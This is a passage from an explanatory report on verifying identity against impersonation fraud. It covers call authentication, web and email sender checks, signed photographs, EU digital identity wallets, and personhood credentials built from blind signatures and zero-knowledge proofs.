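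Countries have not yet agreed who should run the registry. A question-and-answer document, ITU (2022), recorded one presenter's view that the ITU should be the global trust anchor. But in August 2026, *Proposed modifications to E.RAA4Q.TSCA* (2026), a contribution to the ITU group drafting the framework, proposed that the group reconsider giving that role to the ITU's secretariat. A related ITU project, *Requirements for issuing End-Entity and Certification Authority certificates*, covers the certificates themselves. Its supporters include Russia, Brazil, India and a Chinese ministry. Other ITU standards add digital signatures to the signalling between existing networks, which could eventually help with the older links that STIR/SHAKEN cannot use.

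The North American industry has its own initiative, Cross Border Call Authentication, which aims to verify calls even from countries that have not adopted STIR/SHAKEN. Its governing body responded to the FCC's proposals in *Comments of the Cross Border Call Authentication Governance Authority* (2026). The FCC has asked whether the initiative has enough safeguards against foreign companies that misuse it, and whether American authorities could punish them. A shared list of trust anchors would show which foreign company had signed a call, but a regulator in that company's country would still have to act. As Wendt argues, a certificate is of little use if nobody can hold its owner to account.

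### What a verified number tells the treasurer

The treasurer's telephone company can learn from a correct level A that the caller's account has the right to use the displayed number. The signature doesn't cover the call's audio. An impostor can rent a number legally, clone the finance director's voice and call the treasurer with a correct level A. The treasurer may notice that the number is unfamiliar, but the impostor can claim to be travelling or to have borrowed a phone.

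If the call displays the director's real number, level A makes simple spoofing less likely, but the phone could still be stolen, or the phone company that signed the call could be as careless as Lingo. The treasurer can't see which company signed the call or judge how well it checks its customers. The treasurer can avoid relying on the signature by hanging up and calling the number in the staff directory.

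Supporters of STIR/SHAKEN reply that signatures are useful even when the attestation is wrong, because they make calls easier to trace. Without a signature, investigators have to start with the last company that handled the call and ask each company in turn where it got the call. A signature from the originating company identifies it immediately, and the company cannot plausibly deny having signed. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces. In the New Hampshire case, the false attestations gave the FCC grounds to act against Lingo.

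The ability to trace calls is a good argument for keeping the system. Tracing works best against mass calls, because thousands of complaints provide evidence against the same company and regulators can act before the next campaign. It helps much less with a single call to a treasurer, who may send the money within an hour. The trace leads first to a telephone company and then to its customer records. If an AI agent opened the account with a forged identity document, investigators will find the false name it supplied.

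## How institutions prove themselves to the public

Unlike the treasurer, a bank's customer has no staff directory and cannot ask the bank's employee to sign a random number. Banks, ministries and newspapers have therefore tried several other ways to prove who they are to the public. In some, the person's software runs a check and stops if it fails, while in others the software only displays something and the person must notice if it is wrong or missing.

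### Knowing which domain to expect

A web certificate for bank.example only helps a customer who knows that the bank uses that domain and not bank-example.com, and even careful customers may not know this. Unmitigated Risk's *Content is King in Phishing and the Role of Publicly Trusted CAs* gives the example of TD Bank, which issues credit cards under other companies' brands. A cardholder paying a bill may land on a TD Bank domain unrelated to the name on the card.

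Many people also misread addresses. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) showed more than 1,000 people a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. That address belongs to tinyurl.com, because a domain's owner controls everything to the left of it. The researchers, who worked at Google, tried several ways of making the real domain stand out, and none made a significant difference. In *The URLephant in the Room*, one of them, Stark (2019), adds that an attacker can design an address that even an expert could not tell from the real one.

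Software is much better than people at checking whether a domain is the right one. A password manager fills in a password only on the domain where the customer saved it, though the customer can still copy the password into the wrong site by hand. A passkey replaces the password with a key pair, so the customer has nothing to copy, and the customer's device will not use a key made for bank.example to sign in to bank-example.com.

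### The legal name in the address bar

In 2007, certificate authorities (CAs) introduced extended-validation (EV) certificates. Browsers displayed the certificate holder's legal name beside the web address, often in green, so customers could look for a company's name instead of its domain. According to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019), a CA issues an EV certificate only after verifying that the applicant is a genuine legal entity.

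In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, using the same name as the payments company incorporated in Delaware, and bought an Extended Validation (EV) certificate for it. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and Carroll spent less than an hour on it, according to Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). At the time, Safari showed the company name in place of the web address, so an attacker would not have needed a domain resembling Stripe's.

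The CA had made no error, since Carroll did own a company of that name. Comodo CA (2018) revoked the certificate that March because an employee thought it broke the rules against impersonation. Comodo then apologised and offered a new one, since Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. CyberScoop's *It's easy to fake Extended Validation certificates, research shows* quotes Carroll's view that any method of showing users a legal entity is "fatally flawed". Genuine names could also confuse people, as when the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

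Even a unique and familiar name helps only people who look at it. In January 2019, Thompson and colleagues hid the legal name on EV pages from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of users. The form submission rate on those pages was 43.45% with the name and 43.49% without it. Both groups also filled in saved card details about equally often and spent about as long on each page.

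The same team showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw a wrong country code, such as Russia's, beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX [Mexico] on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." People more often said they felt comfortable because they knew the site, saw the padlock or liked the design. An impostor with an AI system can copy the design in minutes and get a padlock for free.

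These studies don't rule out every benefit. The field experiment covered sites that otherwise looked normal, and a missing name might still prompt someone to look harder at an obviously wrong address. Still, Apple removed the name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that Chrome 77 would move it to a panel that opens with a click, because users did not appear to make safer choices when they saw it. Mozilla announced the same change for Firefox 70 in *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019).

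In the discussion after Thayer's notice, Jakob Bohm objected that a customer tricked into visiting a lookalike site would now see the same padlock as on the real one. Peter Gutmann replied that this was how EV worked in theory, and that a decade of data showed it had helped only CAs' balance sheets. Bohm is right that the name carried extra information, but Gutmann's reply is stronger because that information protects only people who notice when it is missing.

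The European Union is bringing the legal name back. Its 2024 regulation on digital identity says that browsers should display the identity in a qualified website authentication certificate, which comes from a supervised issuer, "in a user-friendly manner". *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) describes a bitter dispute in which security researchers and browser makers warned of harm and some supporters of the plan called their arguments disinformation. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) contrasted the plan with years of experience of showing people more security information.

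The technical standards for these certificates apply from January 6, 2027, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025). Firefox has supported the certificates since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Firefox's test code, published on Searchfox, needs two clicks to reach the certified name. In the Chrome experiment, users who saw no legal name opened the equivalent panel on 0.02% of EV page loads. If Firefox users behave similarly, the new certificates will rarely warn anyone.

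### Email: three checks and a logo

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the "From" address, while mail servers use a separate return address to report failed deliveries. The original email system let a sender write anything in both. Three later standards let the receiving server check them against records that domain owners publish in DNS.

**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. When a message arrives with a return address at bank.example, the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the bank's list. A match shows that the bank authorised the server, but the check doesn't cover the address the reader sees. It also tends to fail when someone forwards the message through another server.

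With **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server signs an email's text and selected headers, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the bank's DNS records. A pass shows that a server with the bank's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, provided that the key is too long to break. However, an impostor can sign with a key for a different domain and still write bank.example in the "From" line.

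**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain the reader sees. The bank also publishes a policy for how receivers should handle messages that fail: deliver them as usual ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

| Check | Impostor's mail showing bank.example | Mail from the impostor's own bank-example.com |
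|---|---|---|
| SPF | Can pass, for the impostor's return address | Passes |
| DKIM | Can pass, for the impostor's domain | Passes |
| DMARC | Fails | Passes |

DMARC with a "reject" policy protects a bank's exact domain well and requires no effort from the recipient. It also pushes impostors towards similar domains, such as bank-example.com. An impostor who owns that domain can publish valid records for it, so the mail passes every authentication check and the recipient has to notice that the domain is different.

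Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use three email authentication checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, since February 2024. Microsoft adopted similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. These rules allow a DMARC policy of "none", so a company can comply while receivers still deliver forged mail in its name. The US government was stricter with its civilian agencies, requiring them by October 2018 to adopt a policy of "reject", which tells receivers to refuse mail that fails DMARC.

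A further standard, BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), lets email apps display the sender's logo beside the message. The sender needs a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject". In the strongest form of BIMI, a CA also checks that the organisation owns the logo as a registered trademark, and Gmail then adds a blue tick. An impostor at bank-example.com would struggle to get a certificate for the bank's logo, but can still send the mail without the logo. The reader then has to notice that the logo is missing, much as web users once had to notice a missing company name.

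A false verification tick may be worse than no tick. In 2023 Gmail users received a scammer's email that carried the logo of the delivery company UPS and a blue tick. Google blamed a flaw at a third party and began requiring DKIM for the tick, because SPF alone had been too weak.

### Signed photographs and video

A newspaper has to prove where its pictures come from as well as who is sending them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for this. A camera that follows the standard puts a hash of the image in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a private key. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. A publisher can sign the finished picture with its own key, which links the picture to the newspaper even if the photographer's camera signed nothing.

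The reader's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer's CA on a trust list, which serves the same purpose as a browser's root store. C2PA keeps the list of CAs that may certify cameras and software. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a separate list of certificates for news publishers.

A signature shows that a certified camera processed the file, but it doesn't show that the event happened. Nikon learned this soon after it released firmware for its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Its signing service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need highly trustworthy images. Photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera.

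Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. He used it to make the camera sign an image taken with another camera that had no certificate. Nikon suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors published the company's notice on September 5 in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's file format and inserted the data into a file from a second, uncertified Z6III. He used the multiple-exposure mode to get his certified camera to sign an exact digital copy of the image.

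Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. This hurt honest photographers, because Nikon told them that their existing signed pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. Revocation did not stop the false image everywhere. A camera could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud, and the available checking tools did not look for revocation by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his images correctly failed. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

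Even if signing cameras worked perfectly, someone could use one to photograph a fake image on a screen. The larger problem for readers is that most genuine pictures have no signature, and many websites strip signing records from uploaded files. A reader therefore can't treat an unsigned picture as suspicious. Signing mostly helps an editor or investigator who already wants to check a particular file.

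### Making the institution go first

Some designs require the institution to prove itself before the person does anything. A **restricted domain** requires this proof at registration. Only American government bodies can register a name ending in .gov, and .bank is open only to verified banks and related organisations. A citizen then needs to remember one ending instead of hundreds of domains.

The protection depends on enrolment. In 2019 someone obtained exeterri.gov by filling in a form on the letterhead of Exeter, Rhode Island, and posing as its mayor. The government responded by requiring notarised signatures. An impostor can also avoid enrolment by using an address such as tax.gov.example.com, which the owner of example.com controls. People who misread the tinyurl.com address would probably misread this one too.

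**In-app confirmation** uses the banking app as the trust anchor. Monzo, a British bank, has offered it since 2023. A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be from Monzo can open the app to see whether the bank is calling. An impostor using a cloned voice or a false number cannot change what the app shows, because the information comes from the bank's own systems through an app the customer has already set up. This is much stronger evidence than a name on the call screen, even one supplied through call branding. But the customer has to remember to check the app while a persuasive caller insists that their savings are in immediate danger.

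Under a 2024 European Union regulation, a company that wants data from a European Digital Identity Wallet, the software that holds a person's identity credentials, must register in its home country. It has to state its name, contact details and the data it intends to request, and it may not request any other data. Porcelli explains that the company also needs an access certificate to authenticate itself to the wallet before the wallet presents any data. The detailed registration rules apply from December 24, 2026, so nobody yet knows how well they will work.

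An unregistered impostor should fail this check without the user having to notice anything. National supervisors can also cancel the registration of a company that uses wallets fraudulently. However, a swindler may be able to register a real company, as Carroll did, and the user would still have to judge whether it was the right one. *eIDAS* (2026), by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, argues that draft rules, including those for companies requesting data, leave critical privacy problems unsolved.

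### Who has to notice?

| Design | What software can check by itself | What the person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name in the browser | The CA's signature on the name | Notice a missing or wrong name |
| DMARC with "reject" | That the visible domain authorised the mail | Notice a similar domain |
| Verified email logo | The certificate for the logo | Notice that the logo is missing |
| C2PA signature | The file, the signer and, if switched on, revocation | Look for a signature and judge the signer |
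| .gov or .bank | Control of the domain | Read the ending correctly |
| In-app call confirmation | Whether the bank is calling | Open the app |
| Wallet access certificate | That the company has registered | Judge whether it is the right company |
| Passkey | That the domain matches the saved one | Nothing, when logging in |

The passkey works best because the customer's device has already saved the expected domain. A citizen whom a ministry contacts for the first time has no saved domain, so someone has to decide whether the domain name is right. Browsers can help by warning people about suspicious sites. Unmitigated Risk suggests judging a site by signs such as the age of its domain and its similarity to known sites. Thompson and colleagues favour full-page warnings over small signs of approval, because a warning interrupts people who aren't looking for one.

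Each software check also covers only one channel. DMARC, the passkey and the wallet don't protect a customer when an impostor persuades them by phone to transfer money from the real banking app. In-app confirmation covers the call, but the impostor can claim that the feature is out of order. The bank could instead show a prominent warning in the app when a customer starts a large transfer during a phone call that the bank did not make, so the customer wouldn't have to remember to check.

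## State digital identity and proof of personhood

A passkey relies on an earlier visit, so it can't help a bank identify a new customer or a forum check that a new member is a person. Governments already keep records of who exists, so a state can serve as a trust anchor between strangers. The bank usually needs the customer's name, while the forum may only need to know that a real person is behind each account and that nobody has many accounts.

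### How an EU wallet works

The 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer at least one European Digital Identity Wallet, free for private users. The wallet holds person identification data (PID), a credential in which the state confirms the holder's name, date of birth and similar details. Under EU rules, each PID must be unique within the member state, as Porcelli notes, so it can also serve as evidence that its holder is one particular person and not several.

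Suppose Ana gets a digital identity wallet. Her government first has to establish who she is. Each state builds on its existing electronic identity system, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). Ana's phone then generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected hardware. The state adds the public key to her person identification data (PID) and signs the result.

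When Ana opens a bank account, the bank's software identifies itself, lists the data it is requesting and sends a fresh random number. If Ana approves, her wallet sends the data with the state's signature and signs the random number with the phone's key. The bank then checks both signatures, much as the treasurer's laptop did, using the state's public key as the trust anchor.

Ana can show a bank her name without showing her date of birth. The state signs a list of hashes, each made from one detail and its own random value. Ana's wallet reveals her name and its random value, and the bank recomputes that hash and checks that it is on the signed list. If the hashes didn't include random values, the bank could work out her date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match.

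Two websites that receive the same signed PID can still link Ana's visits by comparing the state's signatures. To prevent this, the state can issue her a batch of copies with different signatures and keys, and her wallet can use each copy once. The websites then can't link her visits by themselves, but they can with the state's help, because the state knows which copies it gave her.

### Who has met the deadline

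EU member states have until December 24, 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline.

Other counts are slightly higher. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) found in September that three states had delivered and expected the other 24 to be late. An online tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, also listed three wallets in production on October 26, those of Denmark, France and Italy. All three were still waiting for formal EU notification, and Denmark's lacked some required functions. Euronews' *EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026) instead named Italy, France and Finland as the leaders, although the tracker listed Finland's wallet as still in a closed pilot. So a few countries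 have working apps, but none of these reports shows one that has completed the whole process.

Certification has caused part of the delay. RIA says three unnamed states had applied for official approval by May 2026 and would need certified wallets for cross-border use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/849* (2025) governs what states must submit for an official list of certified wallets. However, the EU's cybersecurity agency only began consulting on a draft of the common certification scheme in April 2026, according to Interoperable Europe, and the Latvian official said in December that the requirements were still unfinished.

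The apps also have trouble working together. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* describes tests with wallets from 11 member states. Of the 570 tests between participants' systems, 74% succeeded, compared with only 44% of the 101 tests against the Commission's reference software.

Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on January 2, 2027, with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Latvia now expects to follow in the first half of 2027. Estonia, whose people have used electronic identity for years, opened its wallet tender only in May 2026 and thought signing a contract could take about a year.

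Public services that require electronic identification must accept the wallets from the end of 2026. Certain private companies, possibly including banks and telephone companies, must accept them from a year later. Using a wallet remains voluntary for individuals.

### Mobile driving licences and Aadhaar

A mobile driving licence works much like a PID. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5, a licensing authority signs the driver's details along with a public key from the driver's phone, and the driver chooses which details to show. The main difference in the United States is the number of trust anchors, since each state's licensing agency signs with its own key. An airport or a bar therefore needs a list of the agencies' public keys, which the agencies' association distributes. The standard also has an optional mode in which the checker fetches the data directly from the agency,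 which would tell the agency where people use their licences.

India's Aadhaar system relies on a central database. At enrolment, the Unique Identification Authority of India records a person's ten fingerprints, both irises and face, searches the database for a match and, if it finds none, issues a 12-digit number. More than 1.3 billion people have received one. When a customer opens an account, the bank can send the number with either a fingerprint or a one-time code to the central system and receive a yes-or-no answer.

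The bank therefore trusts a live answer from the central database, whereas a European bank would trust a signature it can check itself. Aadhaar users don't need a smartphone, which matters a great deal in a country with many poor people. But live checks fail when the central system is down, and they leave a record there. India has since added signed files and QR codes that a business can check without contacting the database.

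### One credential per person, without a name

All three systems were built mainly to show who someone is. A forum with anonymous members needs something different. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential with two properties:

- The issuer gives each eligible person at most one.
- The holder appears at each service under a separate pseudonym, and nobody can link the pseudonyms or trace them to the holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

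The forum could then allow one account per credential. If it banned Ana for abuse, she couldn't come back under a new name, even though the forum would never learn her real one. A legislature could accept one message a week from each credential, which would seriously hinder anyone trying to repeat the experiment with 30,000 emails from invented constituents.

Adler and colleagues base their argument on AI systems' inability to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The offline limit helps only if the issuer meets people or checks something physical. An issuer that enrols people by selfie gives up this advantage, as the government tests of document and liveness checks showed. Adler and colleagues urge standards bodies to reconsider how far they trust selfies.

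The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a site that accepts five issuers may admit the same person five times. Adler and colleagues still want several issuers, so that people can choose between, say, a government and a biometric scheme, and no single issuer controls access. This is reasonable for a forum, where five accounts per person are much less harmful than five thousand, but not for a vote. Voters would all have to use the same issuer, or the issuers would have to compare their lists of people, which would expose more personal data.

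### Irises, accounts and phone numbers

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses the iris to tell people apart. A person looks into a spherical camera called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits. World compares these bits with those of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, World adds a public value generated by the person's phone to a list of verified people. The phone can later prove that it holds the secret corresponding to one entry on the list without revealing which entry. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million people enrolled.

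Checking a face or iris against millions of others requires a much lower error rate than comparing a selfie with one photo. At the rate NIST allows for selfies, one false match in 10,000, a newcomer compared with the 18 million people enrolled in World would falsely match about 1,800 of them. To turn away fewer than 1% of honest newcomers, World needs a false match rate below about one in 1.8 billion. India, with more than 1.3 billion people enrolled, would need one in 130 billion. This is why World uses irises and India collects both irises and all ten fingerprints.

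Regulators have objected to World's collection of biometric data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same two months later after finding the collection unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for scans because the money could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there.

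World says that it deletes the images its Orb takes and splits the iris data between several institutions so that none of them can read it. That answers part of the privacy complaint. But in December 2024 Bavaria's regulator told World to let people have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of one credential per person. Someone who had their iris data erased and then enrolled again would have two credentials unless World could cancel the first, which is difficult because World designed the credentials so that nobody can tell which one belongs to which person.

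Other designs would require neither government ID nor biometrics. PACT, announced in June 2026, and its companion protocol MoLE would let a browser prove anonymously that its user has something scarce, such as an established account, a subscription or a phone number. Enrolment is easy because most people already have one of these. Porcelli objects that an attacker pays no more for them than an honest user does. If a phone number costs $2, an attacker can invent 1,000 people for $2,000. That price may deter spammers but not someone trying to sway an election.

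| Root | What an attacker needs for a second identity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State records | A false enrolment, or a PID from a second state | The state decides who has one |
| World's iris scans | Another person's eyes, or a way to fool the Orb | A private operator collects biometric data |
| Accounts and phone numbers | Another account or number | Attackers can buy them in bulk |

### Signing a token without seeing it

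A state or company that checks people must know something about them, but a website should learn only that a user passed the check. A blind signature separates what the checker knows from what the website learns. David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for anonymous electronic payments.

A variation of the small RSA example from the beginning shows how it works. The issuer's public key is now the pair (55, 3) and its private key is 27. Each step keeps only the remainder after division by 55.

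1. Ana's browser picks the number 9 as its token and 2 as a secret blinding factor. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is entitled to a token, raises 17 to the 27th power, gets 8 and sends it back.
3. The browser divides 8 by the blinding factor, 2, and gets 4. This is the issuer's signature on 9.
4. Ana later shows a website the token 9 and the signature 4. The website computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 9, so the signature is valid.

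The division works because raising a number to the 27th power undoes cubing. When the issuer signs 9 × 2³, the result is the signature on 9 multiplied by 2, and the browser can divide out the 2.

The issuer saw 17 and 8, and the website saw 9 and 4. Even if they compare records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together. Someone with the token 8 and the blinding factor 4 would also have sent 17, because 8 × 4³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. Their final signature would have been 2. Every other token that shares no factor with 55 also has a blinding factor that produces 17. More computing power doesn't help the issuer, because 17 contains no information about which of these tokens Ana chose.

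In this toy version, Ana could cheat by getting two tokens from one answer, because the issuer's answer, 8, is also a valid signature on 17. Real schemes prevent this by accepting only numbers in a special format computed from a hash, which a blinded number almost never has.

### Nullifiers and zero-knowledge proofs

A website can stop Ana from spending a blind token twice by keeping a list of the tokens it has seen. But she needs a new token each time. A nullifier allows her to use one credential repeatedly while still exposing a second use where only one is allowed. Her phone computes it from a secret tied to her credential:

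nullifier = Hash(secret, site, period)

If Ana tries to open a second account on the forum in the same year, her phone produces the same nullifier and the forum rejects the attempt. On another site, her phone produces a different nullifier, and nobody without the secret can tell that the two belong to one person. The formula must include the site for this to work. Porcelli points out that MoLE's nullifier depends only on the credential and the period, so it either identifies the user across sites or limits them to one site per period.

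Ana could cheat by making up a new secret, so she also has to prove that the nullifier comes from the secret in a genuine credential. Showing the credential would identify her, so she needs a zero-knowledge proof.

A simple zero-knowledge proof, devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows that someone knows a secret exponent. Suppose Ana's secret is 7. Her public value is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents that differ by a multiple of 11 give the same value.

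1. Ana's phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The website sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3 on division by 11, and sends 3.
4. The website checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ on division by 23. Both sides leave 8, so it accepts.

Someone who doesn't know the 7 can prepare a first number that fits one particular challenge, but will be caught if any of the other ten comes up. Real systems have so many possible challenges that guessing is hopeless. The website learns nothing about the 7, because anyone who knew the challenge beforehand could have produced the same three numbers without knowing the 7, by choosing the final answer first and working backwards to a first number that fits.

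A proof about a PID must also show that the state signed the PID, that it belongs to this phone, and that it has neither expired nor been revoked. Porcelli describes a scheme called Longfellow that produces such a proof on a phone in under a second, without changing how the state issues the credential. It isn't ready to replace tokens, because the published version has to reveal at least one detail from the credential and has no pseudonym or nullifier, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable Longfellow.

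### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's proposal, the Clear Human Web, tries to do without the missing parts. It would be a section of the public web that admits only visitors for whom a person vouches, using the PID as the root and blind signatures to hide the person's name. Each person would get k new tokens per period, called an epoch. Nobody has built it yet, but most of the pieces exist.

1. Ana's browser asks an issuer for tokens. The issuer asks her wallet to prove that she has a PID, without requesting her name or any other detail, and to supply a pseudonym that the wallet generates for this issuer alone.
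2. The issuer checks the state's signature and whether the PID is still valid. It records only the pseudonym and how often it has supplied tokens to it.
3. The browser sends k blinded random numbers. The issuer signs them, and the browser removes the blinding and stores the tokens.
4. When Ana visits a participating site, a program in front of it, called the gate, asks for a token from one of the issuers it accepts. The browser sends one.
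5. The gate checks the signature with the issuer's public key and refuses any token it has seen before. It then opens a session of limited length, during which Ana can read without spending more tokens.
6. At the end of the epoch, the issuer changes its key and all the old tokens expire.

Only the issuer deals with the wallet, so by Porcelli's reading of the rules, only the issuer has to register with the authorities. A small website needs only the gate and a public list of issuers and their keys. That list is the trust anchor for every site that uses it, much like a browser's root store, and Porcelli leaves open who should maintain it. The list also prevents an issuer from signing Ana's tokens with a key unique to her and recognising them by it, because her browser accepts only the key on the list.

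Publishers also have to prove personhood. An issuer blind-signs the site's domain name, and the gate shows visitors the result as a badge. The badge shows that some person vouched for the site, but not that the person wrote its contents or that the contents are true. A site can also let search engines and other declared crawlers in by a separate route, using signed requests.

The design hides Ana's reading well but not perfectly. If she collects tokens at 9:00 and someone visits a site at 9:01, an issuer that compares records with the site can guess it was her, so the browser should collect tokens well in advance. Her network address can also link her visits, as on any other website. If the state runs the issuer, it can learn who has collected tokens, though not where they used them. The state could also stop someone from getting more tokens by revoking their PID.

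### How many visitors one person can be

Porcelli states the limit as a formula. Let N be the number of separate visitors that one person can appear to be on one site in one epoch. If the site accepts several issuers and issuer i hands out kᵢ tokens, then

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

The limit holds if every accepted issuer is honest and each person uses only one pseudonym with each issuer. A dishonest issuer could sign any number of tokens for a bot operator, and every site that accepts that issuer would let the bots in until the issuer was removed from the list.

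Today's wallets don't enforce the one-pseudonym rule. Under the current technical concept, a user may have several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and may delete one and create another. Nothing ties a pseudonym to the PID that the wallet shows with it, so the issuer can't tell whether two pseudonyms belong to Ana or to two people. Ana can therefore collect another k tokens each time she shows her PID with a new pseudonym. A person may also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

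The issuer could count PIDs instead, since it sees one whenever it supplies tokens. But that relies on recognising the same PID each time, and would fail once wallets protected privacy by presenting a new copy each time. The proper fix is a wallet that allows each person only one pseudonym per issuer. The EU's technical framework lists this as a requirement, but no wallet supports it.

Even with that repair, k would have to be large, because a token works on any site and Ana's supply has to cover all her browsing. If she opens 20 sessions a day and an epoch lasts 30 days, she needs 600 tokens. She could spend them all on one forum and look like 600 people, or 6,000 if she had ten pseudonyms. If each session allowed 30 pages a minute for an hour, a program could use her 600 tokens to copy more than a million pages. The gate limits scraping and spam, which today cost almost nothing, but it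 can't yet support a fair poll.

Tokens tied to a single site would allow a much smaller k. Porcelli's design offers them as an option, but the browser has to fetch one on the first visit to each site, so the issuer learns when Ana was browsing. The long-term answer would be a zero-knowledge proof of having a PID, with a nullifier for each site. Each person could then appear once per site per epoch, no issuer would be needed, and a site could ban an abusive visitor for the rest of the epoch without learning who it was. Websites couldn't add either improvement without the wallet makers.

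### False people and the wrong person

The mathematics guarantees one set of tokens per pseudonym, or at best per PID. Whether that means one set per person depends on how carefully the state enrols people. If a state issued 10 million PIDs and one in a thousand was false, 10,000 invented people would each have their own tokens.

By the earlier estimates, getting a false credential through a remote check that performs about as badly as NIST allows would cost an attacker about $286 on average. Spread over the first month's 600 tokens, that is 48 cents per false visitor, and later months' tokens are free until somebody discovers the fraud. The best document and liveness checks would raise the cost to about $13,400 per credential, or $22 per visitor in the first month. An in-person check would raise it much further.

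An attacker would look for the member state with the weakest enrolment, much as an attacker on the web can look for the most careless certificate authority. A site that admits people from all 27 states is therefore only as secure as that state's enrolment. The uniqueness rule forbids two PIDs for one person in the same state, but a dual citizen could perhaps get one from each country. Even with honest enrolment, people can rent out their tokens or let an AI agent use them, and people without a PID can't take part.

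A more basic problem for the treasurer is that the criminal who imitates the finance director is usually a real person, with a genuine PID and a full supply of tokens, who can pass a proof-of-personhood check. If the caller who used the lawyer's voice in the Fideuram fraud was a human speaking through voice-cloning software, such a check would have let the caller through. It would stop an AI agent working alone, but only until its operator lent it a credential. The treasurer needs to know the caller's name, which proof of personhood is designed to hide.

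The director could show the name in the PID instead, if the company had registered to ask for it. This is much stronger evidence than a face on a screen. But the PID contains a legal name but no job title, and many people share a name. The treasurer still needs the company's own record of which Maria Rossi is the finance director.

A PID would probably help the company most at enrolment and account recovery. The security office could compare a new employee's PID with the passport it saw at the job interview, and record it alongside the employee's key. When someone later calls the help desk about a lost password, the agent could ask for the same PID before resetting anything. Under that rule, the caller in the Clorox case, who got new passwords just by asking, would have needed the employee's unlocked phone.

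## Checks between people who already know each other

A treasurer and a finance director who have already met don't need a government or a certificate authority to confirm each other's identity. An earlier meeting or an existing account can serve as a trust anchor if the two parties used it to exchange something an impostor lacks, such as a phone number, a secret word or a public key. Later checks only have to establish that this is the same party as before. They don't require anyone to certify a legal name, so there is no issuer for an impostor to deceive.

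This doesn't help strangers, who have not exchanged anything yet. It also preserves early mistakes. If the treasurer's first contact with the "director" was with an impostor, the impostor will pass every later check.

### Calling back

The impostor could defeat a call-back to the number in the staff directory only by controlling the director's phone, persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card, or changing the directory beforehand. A request to change a directory number therefore deserves as much care as a request for money.

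A call-back also fails if nobody answers. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many already checked suspicious stories directly with relatives, but some said this would not work if they couldn't reach the relative immediately. An impostor can strike while the director is on a flight, so the company needs to decide in advance that it won't pay if the call goes unanswered.

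### Code words

Many people in the focus groups had also agreed on code words with their families. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested scam calls on seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned familiar voice and a trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive, and participants saw code words as the only immediate defence.

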